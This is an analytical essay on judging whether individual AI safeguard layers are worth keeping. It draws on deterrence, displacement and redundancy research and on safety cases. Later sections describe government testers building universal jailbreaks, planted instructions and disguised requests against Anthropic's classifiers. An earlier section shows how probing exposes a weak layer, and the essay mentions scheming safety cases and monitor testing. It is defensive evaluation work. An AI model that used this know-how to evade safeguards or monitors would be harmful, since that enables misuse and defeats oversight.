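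### Permission and dangerous outputs

Testers need written permission from the developer that covers the accounts, the kinds of request and the dates. Without it, outsiders risk a ban or a lawsuit, and a realistic test might lead a reviewer to call the police. Two or three people outside the safeguards team should hold a sealed list of the test accounts and be able to stop a report before it leaves the company. If the list leaks, they have to tell the testers at once, which TSA failed to do in 2006. The developer's permission isn't always enough, because in many countries some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to create even for a test.

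A successful test may also produce something dangerous. Airport testers avoid this by carrying simulated bombs. The nearest equivalent for AI is a question that the safeguards should block but whose answer is harmless, for instance because it is in textbooks. A classifier may treat such questions differently from dangerous ones, so testers should first compare how it handles both in a closed environment. If a test requires a dangerous question, they should keep the answer on a restricted system, let as few people as possible grade it, and delete it after recording the score. The Microsoft-led team gave an outside biosecurity organization control of its most sensitive data, and that organization decides who may see it.

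Too much secrecy about test results can keep weaknesses from being fixed, as the 2025 airport audit showed. The staff who can fix a weakness need enough detail to do so, even if the public gets only the miss rates and confidence intervals. Each weakness should have a named owner and a deadline, such as the 60 days TSA adopted. The independent team should then test the fix with new cases, because a safeguard that catches the original cases may recognize only those.

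## Deterrence, displacement and redundancy that backfires

Covert tests show what happens to people who attack a safeguard, but not how many it discourages from trying. A layer that deters attackers can give real protection without ever catching anyone, but its record of zero catches then looks the same as that of a layer that misses every attack.

### When an attack is worth trying

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an attacker, each attempt costs 5, and getting caught costs 50. If the attacker thinks the chance of getting caught is q, the expected payoff is

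100(1 − q) − 50q − 5 = 95 − 150q

The payoff is positive only when q is below about 63%, so an attacker who expects a higher risk will stay away. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so a layer that catches 20% of attacks still deters this attacker if it has a reputation for catching 70%. The attacker then expects a payoff of −10, although the true payoff is 65, and the deterrence ends when the attacker finds that out.

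While attackers believe it, a bluff can protect far better than the layer's real performance would. If 100 such attackers know the true figure, they all attack and 80 succeed. If they all believe the 70% figure at first and only ten check it, those ten attack and eight succeed. But if one of the ten publishes the result, the number of successful attacks can rise to 80.

The penalty matters as well as the chance of getting caught. With no penalty, the attacker in this example will try unless the chance of failure is above 95%. A refusal from an AI model often carries almost no penalty, because the user loses a few seconds and can rephrase the request. A ban with a penalty of 10 would lower the threshold to about 86%.

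There is evidence that many hijackers weighed costs and benefits this way, though some attackers don't. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) reviews a 1978 study in which the economist William Landes found that hijackings in the United States fell when the chance of arrest rose and when prison sentences grew longer. Armed marshals on flights had no detectable deterrent effect, perhaps because their identities were secret. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) likewise found fewer new attempts once metal detectors and police at checkpoints had made arrest more certain.

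### How probing exposes a bluff

Someone who tests an AI safeguard may risk only a refusal, rather than the prison sentence they would risk by testing an airport metal detector with a real gun. Ten test requests are usually enough to tell a layer that blocks 70% of attempts from one that blocks 20%. The weaker layer would block four or fewer of the ten about 97% of the time, and the stronger one only about 5% of the time.

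Probing a layer is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to gain more from the answer than they lose by probing. Suppose the attacker is 90% sure that the layer catches 70% of attacks, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it catches only 20%. On those odds, attacking isn't worthwhile. Learning the true catch rate would be worth up to 6.5, because there is a 10% chance of discovering that an attack is worth 65. If ten test requests have no downside, the attacker should send them. If each request reduces the attacker's payoff by 1, the total loss of 10 exceeds the value of the answer.

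Identity checks and bans make probing more expensive. If every blocked request costs the attacker an account worth 5, ten probes of the stronger layer would cost about 35. Delaying the bans probably helps too, because the attacker can't easily tell which request caused the ban. But an attacker who plans 100 attacks would pay up to 650 for the same information, so these measures work best against attackers who plan only a few.

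They also depend on accounts being hard to replace. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. The operators had tried to hide their Russian origins, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) adds that they used VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting from. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards. A bluff is unlikely to fool such attackers for long.

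### The case for and against sham measures

Deterrence is the best argument for a measure that does little else. A fake camera costs less than a real one and may work just as well on a thief who doesn't look closely. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, a 2010 conference paper, argues that a sham measure can also help negotiators, who can agree on it more easily than on a rigorous one and use it as a stand-in while they work out something better. Such a measure can also give inspectors a reason to enter a nuclear facility, where they may learn a lot from informal observation and conversation.

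The paper mainly warns about theater that people don't recognize as theater, or that they come to prefer to real security. This is a serious risk for AI safeguards, because a claim that deters attackers can also mislead the developer's own release committee and its regulator. The developer could give them the true figure in confidence, but the bluff gets harder to keep up as more people know it.

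A sham measure is easiest to justify when it is temporary, the people responsible for safety know how well it really performs, and nobody uses it as a reason to take more risk. It is a poor choice against attackers who can test it thousands of times, because they can discover that it is a sham. A modest layer that works as described does not depend on deceiving them.

### Metal detectors and hidden car trackers

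Deterring an attack on one target can push the attacker toward another, which criminologists call displacement. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for this in quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model that let a change in one type of attack affect the others. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Stronger embassy defenses likewise reduced hostage-takings inside embassies but increased assassinations.

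Gaibulloev and Sandler later estimated that metal detectors prevented just over 12 hijackings a quarter worldwide, while other hostage incidents rose by about four a quarter at first and just over five in the longer run. Most of the reduction in hostage incidents therefore remained. But attacks that killed or injured people rose by about nine a quarter at first and 12 in the longer run. Few hijackings before 2001 had caused many casualties, so a count of incidents alone could hide an increase in harm.

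Other estimates suggest more complete displacement. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarizes a review that pooled five studies of airport security. The review found about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, with no significant effect on the total number of attacks. In Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complicated attacks.

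None of these estimates is very reliable. *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. The studies of metal detectors compare periods before and after 1973, so anything else that changed terrorism around then could distort the results. The fall in hijackings is well supported, but how far other attacks offset it is much less certain.

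A hidden safeguard can instead protect people who don't have it. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that police can switch on remotely if the car is stolen. Thieves in the United States couldn't tell which cars had one, so every car in the area became riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in cities where Lojack was available, while other crimes hardly changed.

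According to the NBER research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three transmitters in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit, mostly through a better chance of getting a stolen car back. A transmitter did not make a buyer's car less likely to be stolen than a neighbor's. Private buyers would therefore install far fewer transmitters than would be best for everyone.

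In Mexico, the same device had a different effect because thieves knew which cars had it. Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four states and advertised it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) estimates that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, preventing about 119 thefts a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars of the same models in states without Lojack, which offset about 18% of the reduction. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, probably because many thieves wanted parts for particular models.

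### Moving to a weaker AI model

An attacker blocked by one AI model can try another, often within minutes. A safeguard can therefore protect its developer more than it protects society. Suppose 100 people ask one company's model for help with an attack and a new layer stops 80 of them. If 50 of those 80 switch to a competitor's model and 40 get the help they need there, the layer has prevented 80 successes at the first company but only 40 overall.

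Displacement does less harm if the other model is less capable. A weak model may be good enough for someone who wants a convincing scam email, but not for someone who needs to solve a difficult biology problem. The difference in safeguards between models also matters, and FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that it can be large. A developer can roughly estimate the possible displacement by giving the blocked tasks to other available models, as Anthropic did after Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5.

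A refusal doesn't necessarily stop the user's plan. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish a status report on what appeared to be the campaign in progress. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The refusal may have delayed or weakened the campaign, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

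The evidence in Anthropic's September 2026 report is more ambiguous. The report describes notable misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, nearly all of it involving Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos class model was illicit distillation, which means training another model on its outputs without permission. The stronger safeguards on Fable 5 may have deterred attackers or sent them to weaker models, but Fable 5 was also available for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse. The report covers only selected cases, so we can't calculate a displacement rate from it.

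Economists who study terrorism worry that displacement leads governments to spend too much on defending targets. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe two countries that face the same terrorist group. Each gains if its defenses send the group to the other country, so both spend more on defense than they would if they cooperated. Both also spend too little on weakening the group, because each would rather let the other pay for a benefit they share.

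The part about spending too little probably applies to AI better than the part about spending too much. An AI developer doesn't bear most of the harm from an attack planned with its AI, so it may well have too little reason to block one. The model still explains why sharing information is valuable. A user banned by one company can start again elsewhere, so a ban is more likely to reduce harm overall if the company warns other companies and the police, as Anthropic says it does where appropriate.

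### Several kinds of nuclear force

Nuclear deterrence relies on redundancy more than almost any other kind of security. A country wants to have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to retaliate, because an enemy who expects retaliation has good reason not to attack. The United States keeps nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, known as the triad.

Each kind of force is vulnerable to something different. An enemy has to hit missile silos accurately, destroy bombers before they take off, and find submarines at sea. Suppose the enemy has a 60% chance of disabling the silos, a 50% chance of disabling the bombers and a 10% chance of disabling the submarines. If these outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3%.

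Shared systems can undo much of this protection. Bombers and land-based missiles can escape an attack by launching before it arrives, but only with warning, so a failure of the warning system makes both more vulnerable at once. Submarines at sea can survive without warning but still need an order to fire. If the enemy has a 20% chance of destroying the command system that all three forces depend on, the chance of preventing retaliation rises from 3% to about 22%.

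In this example, removing the bombers and land-based missiles would raise the enemy's chance from 22% to 28%. Halving the weakness in the command system would lower it from 22% to about 13%, so a planner with limited money should probably strengthen the command system before adding a fourth kind of force. The command system also faces threats from insiders, and Schouten (2019) warns in *NC3 Insider Threats* that such threats to nuclear command, control and communications can have especially devastating consequences.

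The Cato Institute (2013), a libertarian think tank, argues that the triad grew out of competition between the Navy and the Air Force, and that the strategic arguments came later. It says a smaller, submarine-only arsenal would still deter attacks and would save about $20 billion a year. This disagreement resembles the one about leave-one-out tests. The other forces add little if submarines are almost certain to survive, but they would become important if an enemy learned to find submarines.

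### Sagan's argument against adding guards

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. He also noted that after a disaster, leaders have an incentive to show they are doing something, even if nobody yet knows what would help. Sagan described three ways an extra guard could backfire.

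An extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures take out the other engines. If each engine had a 1% chance of failing, far higher than in reality, the chance of disaster would be 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Sagan says Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

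An insider who helps the attackers is the equivalent, for guards, of an engine fire. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. They also describe the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own guards. Officials had strengthened her security after death threats but concentrated on attacks from outside, and one of the two guards was a new addition.

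Suppose a facility has n guards. The risk of a successful attack by outsiders is 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ, because each guard halves it. The risk from insiders is 0.01n, because each guard adds one percentage point.

| Guards | Outsider risk | Insider risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 3% | 4.25% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 4% | 4.63% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 6% | 6.16% |

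Total risk is lowest with three guards. A fourth lowers outsider risk by about 0.6 points but raises insider risk by 1 point. With six guards, the facility is slightly less safe than with one. A test that used only outside attackers would not show this, because every extra guard would improve the result.

**Shirking.** People may make less effort when they think someone else will do the job. Engineers can usually ignore this when they add backup pumps, but guards know about each other. Bunn and Sagan give a related example from before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base. Two offices of a terrorism task force each thought the other was monitoring the future gunman's emails to a suspected extremist, and neither was. Bunn and Sagan attribute this to misunderstandings and poor information systems rather than laziness.

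A safety measure can make people overconfident and encourage them to take more risk, which Sagan calls overcompensation. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its rockets. Engineers had warned about the cold, but according to Sagan, four managers at the rocket's manufacturer stopped supporting a delay after an official reminded them that the second O-ring backed up the first.

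Sagan's reading of the disaster is open to dispute. The official inquiry emphasized pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept abnormal results as normal. Confidence in the backup could also have contributed.

### Replies to Sagan

The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). Bunn agrees that guards affect one another's performance, and adds reasons why rushed hiring could make guards worse, such as fatigue and weaker background checks. But Bunn points out that Sagan's results depend on numbers nobody has measured.

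In Sagan's example of shirking, a guard working alone stops 75% of attacks, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table gives the share of attacks the whole group stops under each assumption.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
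|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's assumption but much better than one under either of Bunn's. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and the people who run them evidently don't think each guard's effectiveness falls to zero after the first few.

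More guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay if they had enough colleagues to win. A larger force can ensure that nobody performs a critical task alone. In the table of outsider and insider risks, cutting the insider risk to 0.1 points per guard would raise the best number of guards from three to six and lower the total risk to about 0.76%.

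A two-person rule has its own common failure, though. Bunn and Sagan describe a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves took both managers' families hostage, forced the managers to cooperate, and left with £26 million.

Other critics questioned whether Sagan's theory fits the problem. Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in the journal exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan's 2007 conference version of *How a System Backfires* identifies that article as Sagan's. Ghaffarzadegan also reports a reply by George Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards are redundant, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. For example, a fourth guard isn't a backup if it takes four to repel an attack.

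Ghaffarzadegan (2008) then simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that common failures could make security worse as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted effort and made common failures more damaging. Overconfidence didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common failure. The simulation shows how the mechanisms can interact, but its results come from assumed relationships, so it can't show how often real facilities have too many guards.

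Bunn proposed collecting data. American nuclear facilities already run mock attacks with equipment like laser tag gear, and researchers could compare the results for guard forces of different sizes. They would have to account for guards knowing when a mock attack is taking place, which makes them unlikely to shirk. Sagan never said that facilities should stop hiring guards, and he and Bunn recommend genuine defense in depth in their later guide. The argument is a good reason to test an extra layer for harm, but it doesn't justify assuming that the layer is harmful.

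### Evidence from AI systems

Shared failures are well documented in AI safeguards. Yang's AI judges missed many of the same dangerous actions, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's six layers together stopped only slightly more attacks than the best layer alone. Shared weaknesses limit what a new layer adds, but they don't by themselves make the system worse. The guardrails in *NRT-Bench* did make the Claude agents easier to attack, though probably not through any of the mechanisms Sagan described.

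The insider problem is still mainly an analogy. A classifier can't take a bribe, but a new layer often gives more people the power to change a threshold, exempt an account or read stored conversations. If all the layers share one set of administrator accounts, a single dishonest employee or stolen password could disable them all at once, much like the loss of a shared nuclear command system. A developer can check for this before an incident by listing who can switch off each layer and counting the names that appear on every list.

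Shirking is also only an analogy for automated layers, since a classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't become less strict when another classifier is running. But the people around it might. A team could loosen its threshold because it expects another team to catch what it misses, or a reviewer could approve a case too quickly because someone else will see it. A developer could test this by telling a random half of its reviewers that a colleague will check their decisions, then comparing the two groups' miss rates on planted cases.

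Overconfidence is plausible because safeguards do influence what developers release, as Anthropic's broad biology classifier did for Fable 5. Releasing a model because a safeguard is in place can be sensible, but it can also increase expected harm even when the safeguard works. If a classifier halves the attack success rate from 10% to 5%, and the company therefore releases a model whose misuse does three times as much harm, expected harm is half again as high as with the old model and no classifier. Nobody knows whether this has happened, because there is no good estimate of the harm from either kind of model.

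Deterrence may be the hardest effect to measure in AI, because a fall in detected misuse could mean that attackers gave up, moved to another model or became better at hiding. The car tracker studies suggest a way to separate these explanations. A developer could introduce identity checks in some countries before others and compare how the number of harmful attempts changes in each group. It would need to keep its detection methods the same and ask other developers whether their numbers rose at the same time.

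## Deciding what to keep and what evidence to demand

Measuring what a layer adds is useful only if the result can affect whether the developer keeps, repairs, replaces or retires it. A regulator or other outside reviewer has to judge whether the developer's evidence supports that decision.

### Keep, repair, replace or retire

The choice depends mainly on the layer's marginal contribution, its cost and its value as a backup.

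A layer takes computing and staff time, but its false refusals often matter more. The developer should count only the refusals that would disappear if the layer were removed. If two classifiers both block a toxicology student's question, removing one doesn't help the student.

A layer's backup value is what it would add if another layer failed. The developer estimates it by switching off each of the other layers in turn and measuring the layer's contribution again. In the earlier three-layer example, layer A caught only 4 extra attempts out of 1,000 with all layers working, but 360 with B off. That makes A a good backup for B, unless the same outage would disable both.

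| What the tests show | Decision |
|---|---|
| The layer adds protection, now or as a backup, at an acceptable cost | Keep |
| It adds protection but has a fixable fault or too many false refusals | Repair |
| The threat is real, but the layer's design keeps it from catching what the stack misses | Replace |
| It adds little even when other layers fail | Retire |

After a repair, the developer has to retest the whole stack, because a layer can perform better in isolation without adding to the overall protection, as happened with Yang's extra rules for cloud services. A text-only guard that faces image attacks needs replacing, since adjusting its threshold won't let it process images. The old guard should keep running until the new one passes its tests.

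Before retiring a layer, the developer should also find out who uses its output. A classifier that blocks almost nothing the other layers miss may still produce the flags reviewers use to decide which accounts to investigate. An attack success rate would not show the loss of those flags.

### Trial removal in a test copy

Testers use a test copy, which is a closed duplicate of the deployed system, and run the whole-stack test twice, once with the layer and once without it. If the layer is part of a cascade, they first decide what will happen to the cases it used to handle.

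Testing the layer by removing it from the live product could help a real attacker, and the developer can't take back a harmful answer. The developer would also learn very little, even though this test might seem more realistic. Suppose five people a year make a serious attempt and the layer lowers their chance of success by 0.6 percentage points. Removing it would cause one extra success about every 33 years, so a month without incidents is almost no evidence that the layer was useless.

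### A decision that the tests leave open

Suppose the layer is a second output classifier. In the test copy, 40 of 2,000 attempts succeed with it and 52 of 2,000 succeed without it. Its marginal contribution is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.5.

The classifier also refuses 0.04% of legitimate requests that no other layer would refuse. With a million legitimate requests a day, that is 400 a day, or 146,000 a year. If the developer counts each refusal as a $2 loss and spends $700,000 a year on computing and staff, the layer costs about $1 million a year. The developer guesses there will be five serious attempts a year and that each success would do $50 million of harm.

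| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | −0.3 points | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Harm prevented per year | −$0.8 million | $1.5 million | $3.8 million |
| Cost per year | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Net benefit per year | −$1.8 million | $0.5 million | $2.8 million |

The layer is worth keeping if it adds at least 0.4 points, but the interval extends above and below that threshold. More testing could settle the question, but narrowing the margin of error to 0.2 points would take about 43,000 attempts with the layer and as many without it. The decision depends just as much on the guess about how many serious attempts attackers make each year. If there is one instead of five, the layer would have to add 2 points to be worth keeping. Even the high estimate is below that, so in that case the developer should retire the layer.

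It may be easier to decide based on the layer's value as a backup. Suppose the layer adds 18 points whenever the main classifier is down. If that happens 1% of the time, the best estimate rises to about 0.8 points, but the low estimate is still negative. If the main classifier is down more than about 4% of the time, or two weeks a year, even the low estimate exceeds 0.4 points and the developer should keep the layer.

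If the decision is still open, keeping the layer for now is reasonable, because wrongly removing it could do more harm than keeping it for another year. But a developer who always keeps doubtful layers will accumulate many of them, so each one needs an owner, a date for the next test and, if possible, a change that reduces its drawbacks. Here, raising the threshold might prevent many of the false refusals with little loss of protection.

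### Retiring a layer in stages

Developers have published little about how they retire safeguards. The following steps are a proposal:

1. Run stored requests through the test copy, and have people read a sample of those that only this layer would have blocked.
2. In the live product, stop the layer from blocking requests by a small group of vetted customers. Let it continue to score their requests and alert staff.
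3. Extend this to more customers in steps, after writing down which findings would make the developer restore the layer.
4. Switch the layer off, but keep it ready to restore for several months.
5. Delete it only after the remaining stack has passed a new adaptive attack and a covert test.

The second step ends the false refusals for those customers but saves no computing, since the layer still runs. It also carries some risk, so it starts with customers whose identity the developer has checked. The developer should retire one layer at a time and then measure the remaining layers again.

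### Safety cases

Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that industries such as aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare already use safety cases.

The argument starts with a main claim, such as "this model does not raise the expected harm from biological misuse above a stated limit". The developer divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which conclusion fails if a test is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two ways to argue that misuse risk is low. If the model does badly at tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, the developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm. If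 the model does well, the developer has to base the argument on the safeguards.

No safeguard removes all the risk. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers in safety-critical industries have to document everything they did about the risks that remain. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept them or spend more on reducing them. AI developers do some of this already. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which calls for a Safeguards Report that lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm and details how well they work. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

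A safety case can itself become theater if nobody uses it to make decisions. Google DeepMind wrote one about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues its own goals. Outside reviewers couldn't tell whether it had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also reports that the main claim was very broad, although the argument apparently covered only severe harm from misalignment.

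### The UK institute's five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a five-step process:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit who can use the model and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have third parties either gather it or assess it.
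4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification.

The institute recommends showing the justification to relevant third parties and publishing a version, redacted if necessary. In its summary of the third step, it allows attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components". A developer could therefore follow the summary without testing the stack with and without each layer.

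### From red-team hours to expected harm

The institute and its collaborators later showed how such evidence could support a decision. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer uses refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks and bans. It also updates its defenses every 24 hours and pays people who report jailbreaks.

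Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The result is a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours.

Constant bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamer's total for each ban. If a red-teamer spends 40 hours on jailbreaks and would have been banned five times, and a new account takes six hours to get, the total is 70 hours.

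The developer combines and extends the curves, then enters them in an uplift model. Uplift is the extra harm people can do because the AI is available:

uplift = expected harm with the protected AI − expected harm with no AI

Each expected harm is the number of attempts per year, times the damage per success, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance depends on how long the attacker persists, so the model averages it over attackers with different amounts of patience. (In the paper, the formula for harm with no AI uses the success curve for the unprotected AI, apparently a misprint.)

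Safeguards enter the model as delay. Suppose an attacker with the unprotected AI makes Q requests a week, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra weeks. Then

chance of success with the protected AI after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance with the unprotected AI after r/Q weeks

In this hypothetical example, ten attackers a year give up after 10 weeks and another ten after 30. With all the safeguards in place, attackers spend two weeks on evasion for each week of progress, so 30 weeks of effort achieve what 10 would with the unprotected AI. Without bans, they spend only one week on evasion for each week of progress.

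| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance after 30 weeks | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 | none |
| Unprotected AI | 2% | 6% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| All safeguards except bans | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All safeguards | 0.4% | 2% | 0.24 | 0.13 |

If each success did $1 billion of damage, the protected AI would add $130 million of expected harm a year. The developer would compare that with a limit chosen in advance.

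Clymer and colleagues use the model to judge the whole system, but running it with and without a layer also shows how much that layer adds. Here, bans prevent 0.16 successes a year.

The delay formula can overstate how well safeguards work. If evasion takes long enough, the calculated chance of success falls below the chance without AI, and uplift becomes negative. But an attacker who finds the AI too slow can stop using it, so the developer should treat the no-AI chance as the minimum.

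### Which inputs are guesses

Most of the inputs come from expert judgment.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts' estimate |
| Damage per success | Experts' estimate |
| How long attackers persist | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success without AI | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success with the unprotected AI | Experts' estimate, informed by capability tests |
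| Requests an attacker makes per week | Experts' estimate, informed by capability tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team results, extended beyond the test |

If there are five attempts a year instead of 20, uplift in the example falls from 0.13 successes to about 0.03, and with 80 attempts it rises to 0.52. But the safeguards remove about 81% of the unprotected AI's uplift in every case, because the number of attempts changes uplift with and without safeguards by the same factor. The model is therefore more reliable for comparing safeguards than for showing that a risk is below an absolute limit.

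Better experiments could replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should test how much AI increases people's ability to do harm, instead of relying so heavily on benchmarks and red-teaming. These experiments could improve the estimate for the unprotected AI, though they can't show how many people will attempt an attack.

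The model also makes six simplifying assumptions, "some of which are false", according to Clymer and colleagues. For example, it treats attempts as independent, although one published jailbreak could help many attackers at once, and it assumes that AI helps only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues believe a developer can compensate for all six by choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think such a model is generally better than none.

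### Updating the estimate after release

A safety case can become outdated soon after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer keeps paying red-teamers, who may also search social media and black markets for jailbreaks. The developer updates its risk model with their results. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

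The one-month deadline is arbitrary, so Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need a long time to carry out an attack, so one month is fast enough. A one-month deadline would be much too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and they leave that problem for future work.

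UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible method for developers to adapt. Developers need to update their estimates even for strong systems. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer whose estimate came from manual attacks in January would have had good reason to recalculate it.

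### What government testers found in Anthropic's classifiers

Government institutes have tested some safeguards repeatedly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of voluntary work with the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after release.

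The testers found that planted instructions could mislead early classifiers and disguised requests could get past them. They also developed universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defenses, and used an automated system to build one of them from a weaker attack. Anthropic patched some of these faults, but in one case it decided a patch would not be enough and redesigned the safeguard's architecture to deal with the whole class of attack.

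Anthropic gave the testers models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards. It also gave them the classifiers' scores, details of the design and a list of known weaknesses. Ordinary attackers have much less information, so a successful attack under these conditions doesn't show how quickly a novice would find one. But this access is close to what testers need to measure marginal contributions, because they can run the same attack with and without the safeguards.

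Anthropic's account doesn't include attack success rates, the hours each jailbreak took, or results from before and after the repairs. The tests found real weaknesses and led to changes, but outsiders can't tell how much safer those changes made the system.

### When red-teaming is theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it or what the testers should report.

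All six exercises found harmful or risky behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published examples of their findings. Testers with little time tended to look for problems that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Feffer and colleagues also pointed out that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to block one.

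The six cases are not a representative sample, and companies may have done more in private. A test wasn't necessarily theater just because the model came out anyway, since the developer may have fixed the problem first. Feffer and colleagues also thought red-teaming was valuable, because in every case it revealed problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they objected to treating it as sufficient.

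Testing has improved a lot since then. The government institutes had months to test Anthropic's classifiers, whereas crowdworkers in some earlier exercises spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. FAR.AI runs the same attacks on several companies' models for its leaderboard. By July 2026, UK AISI was also testing the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

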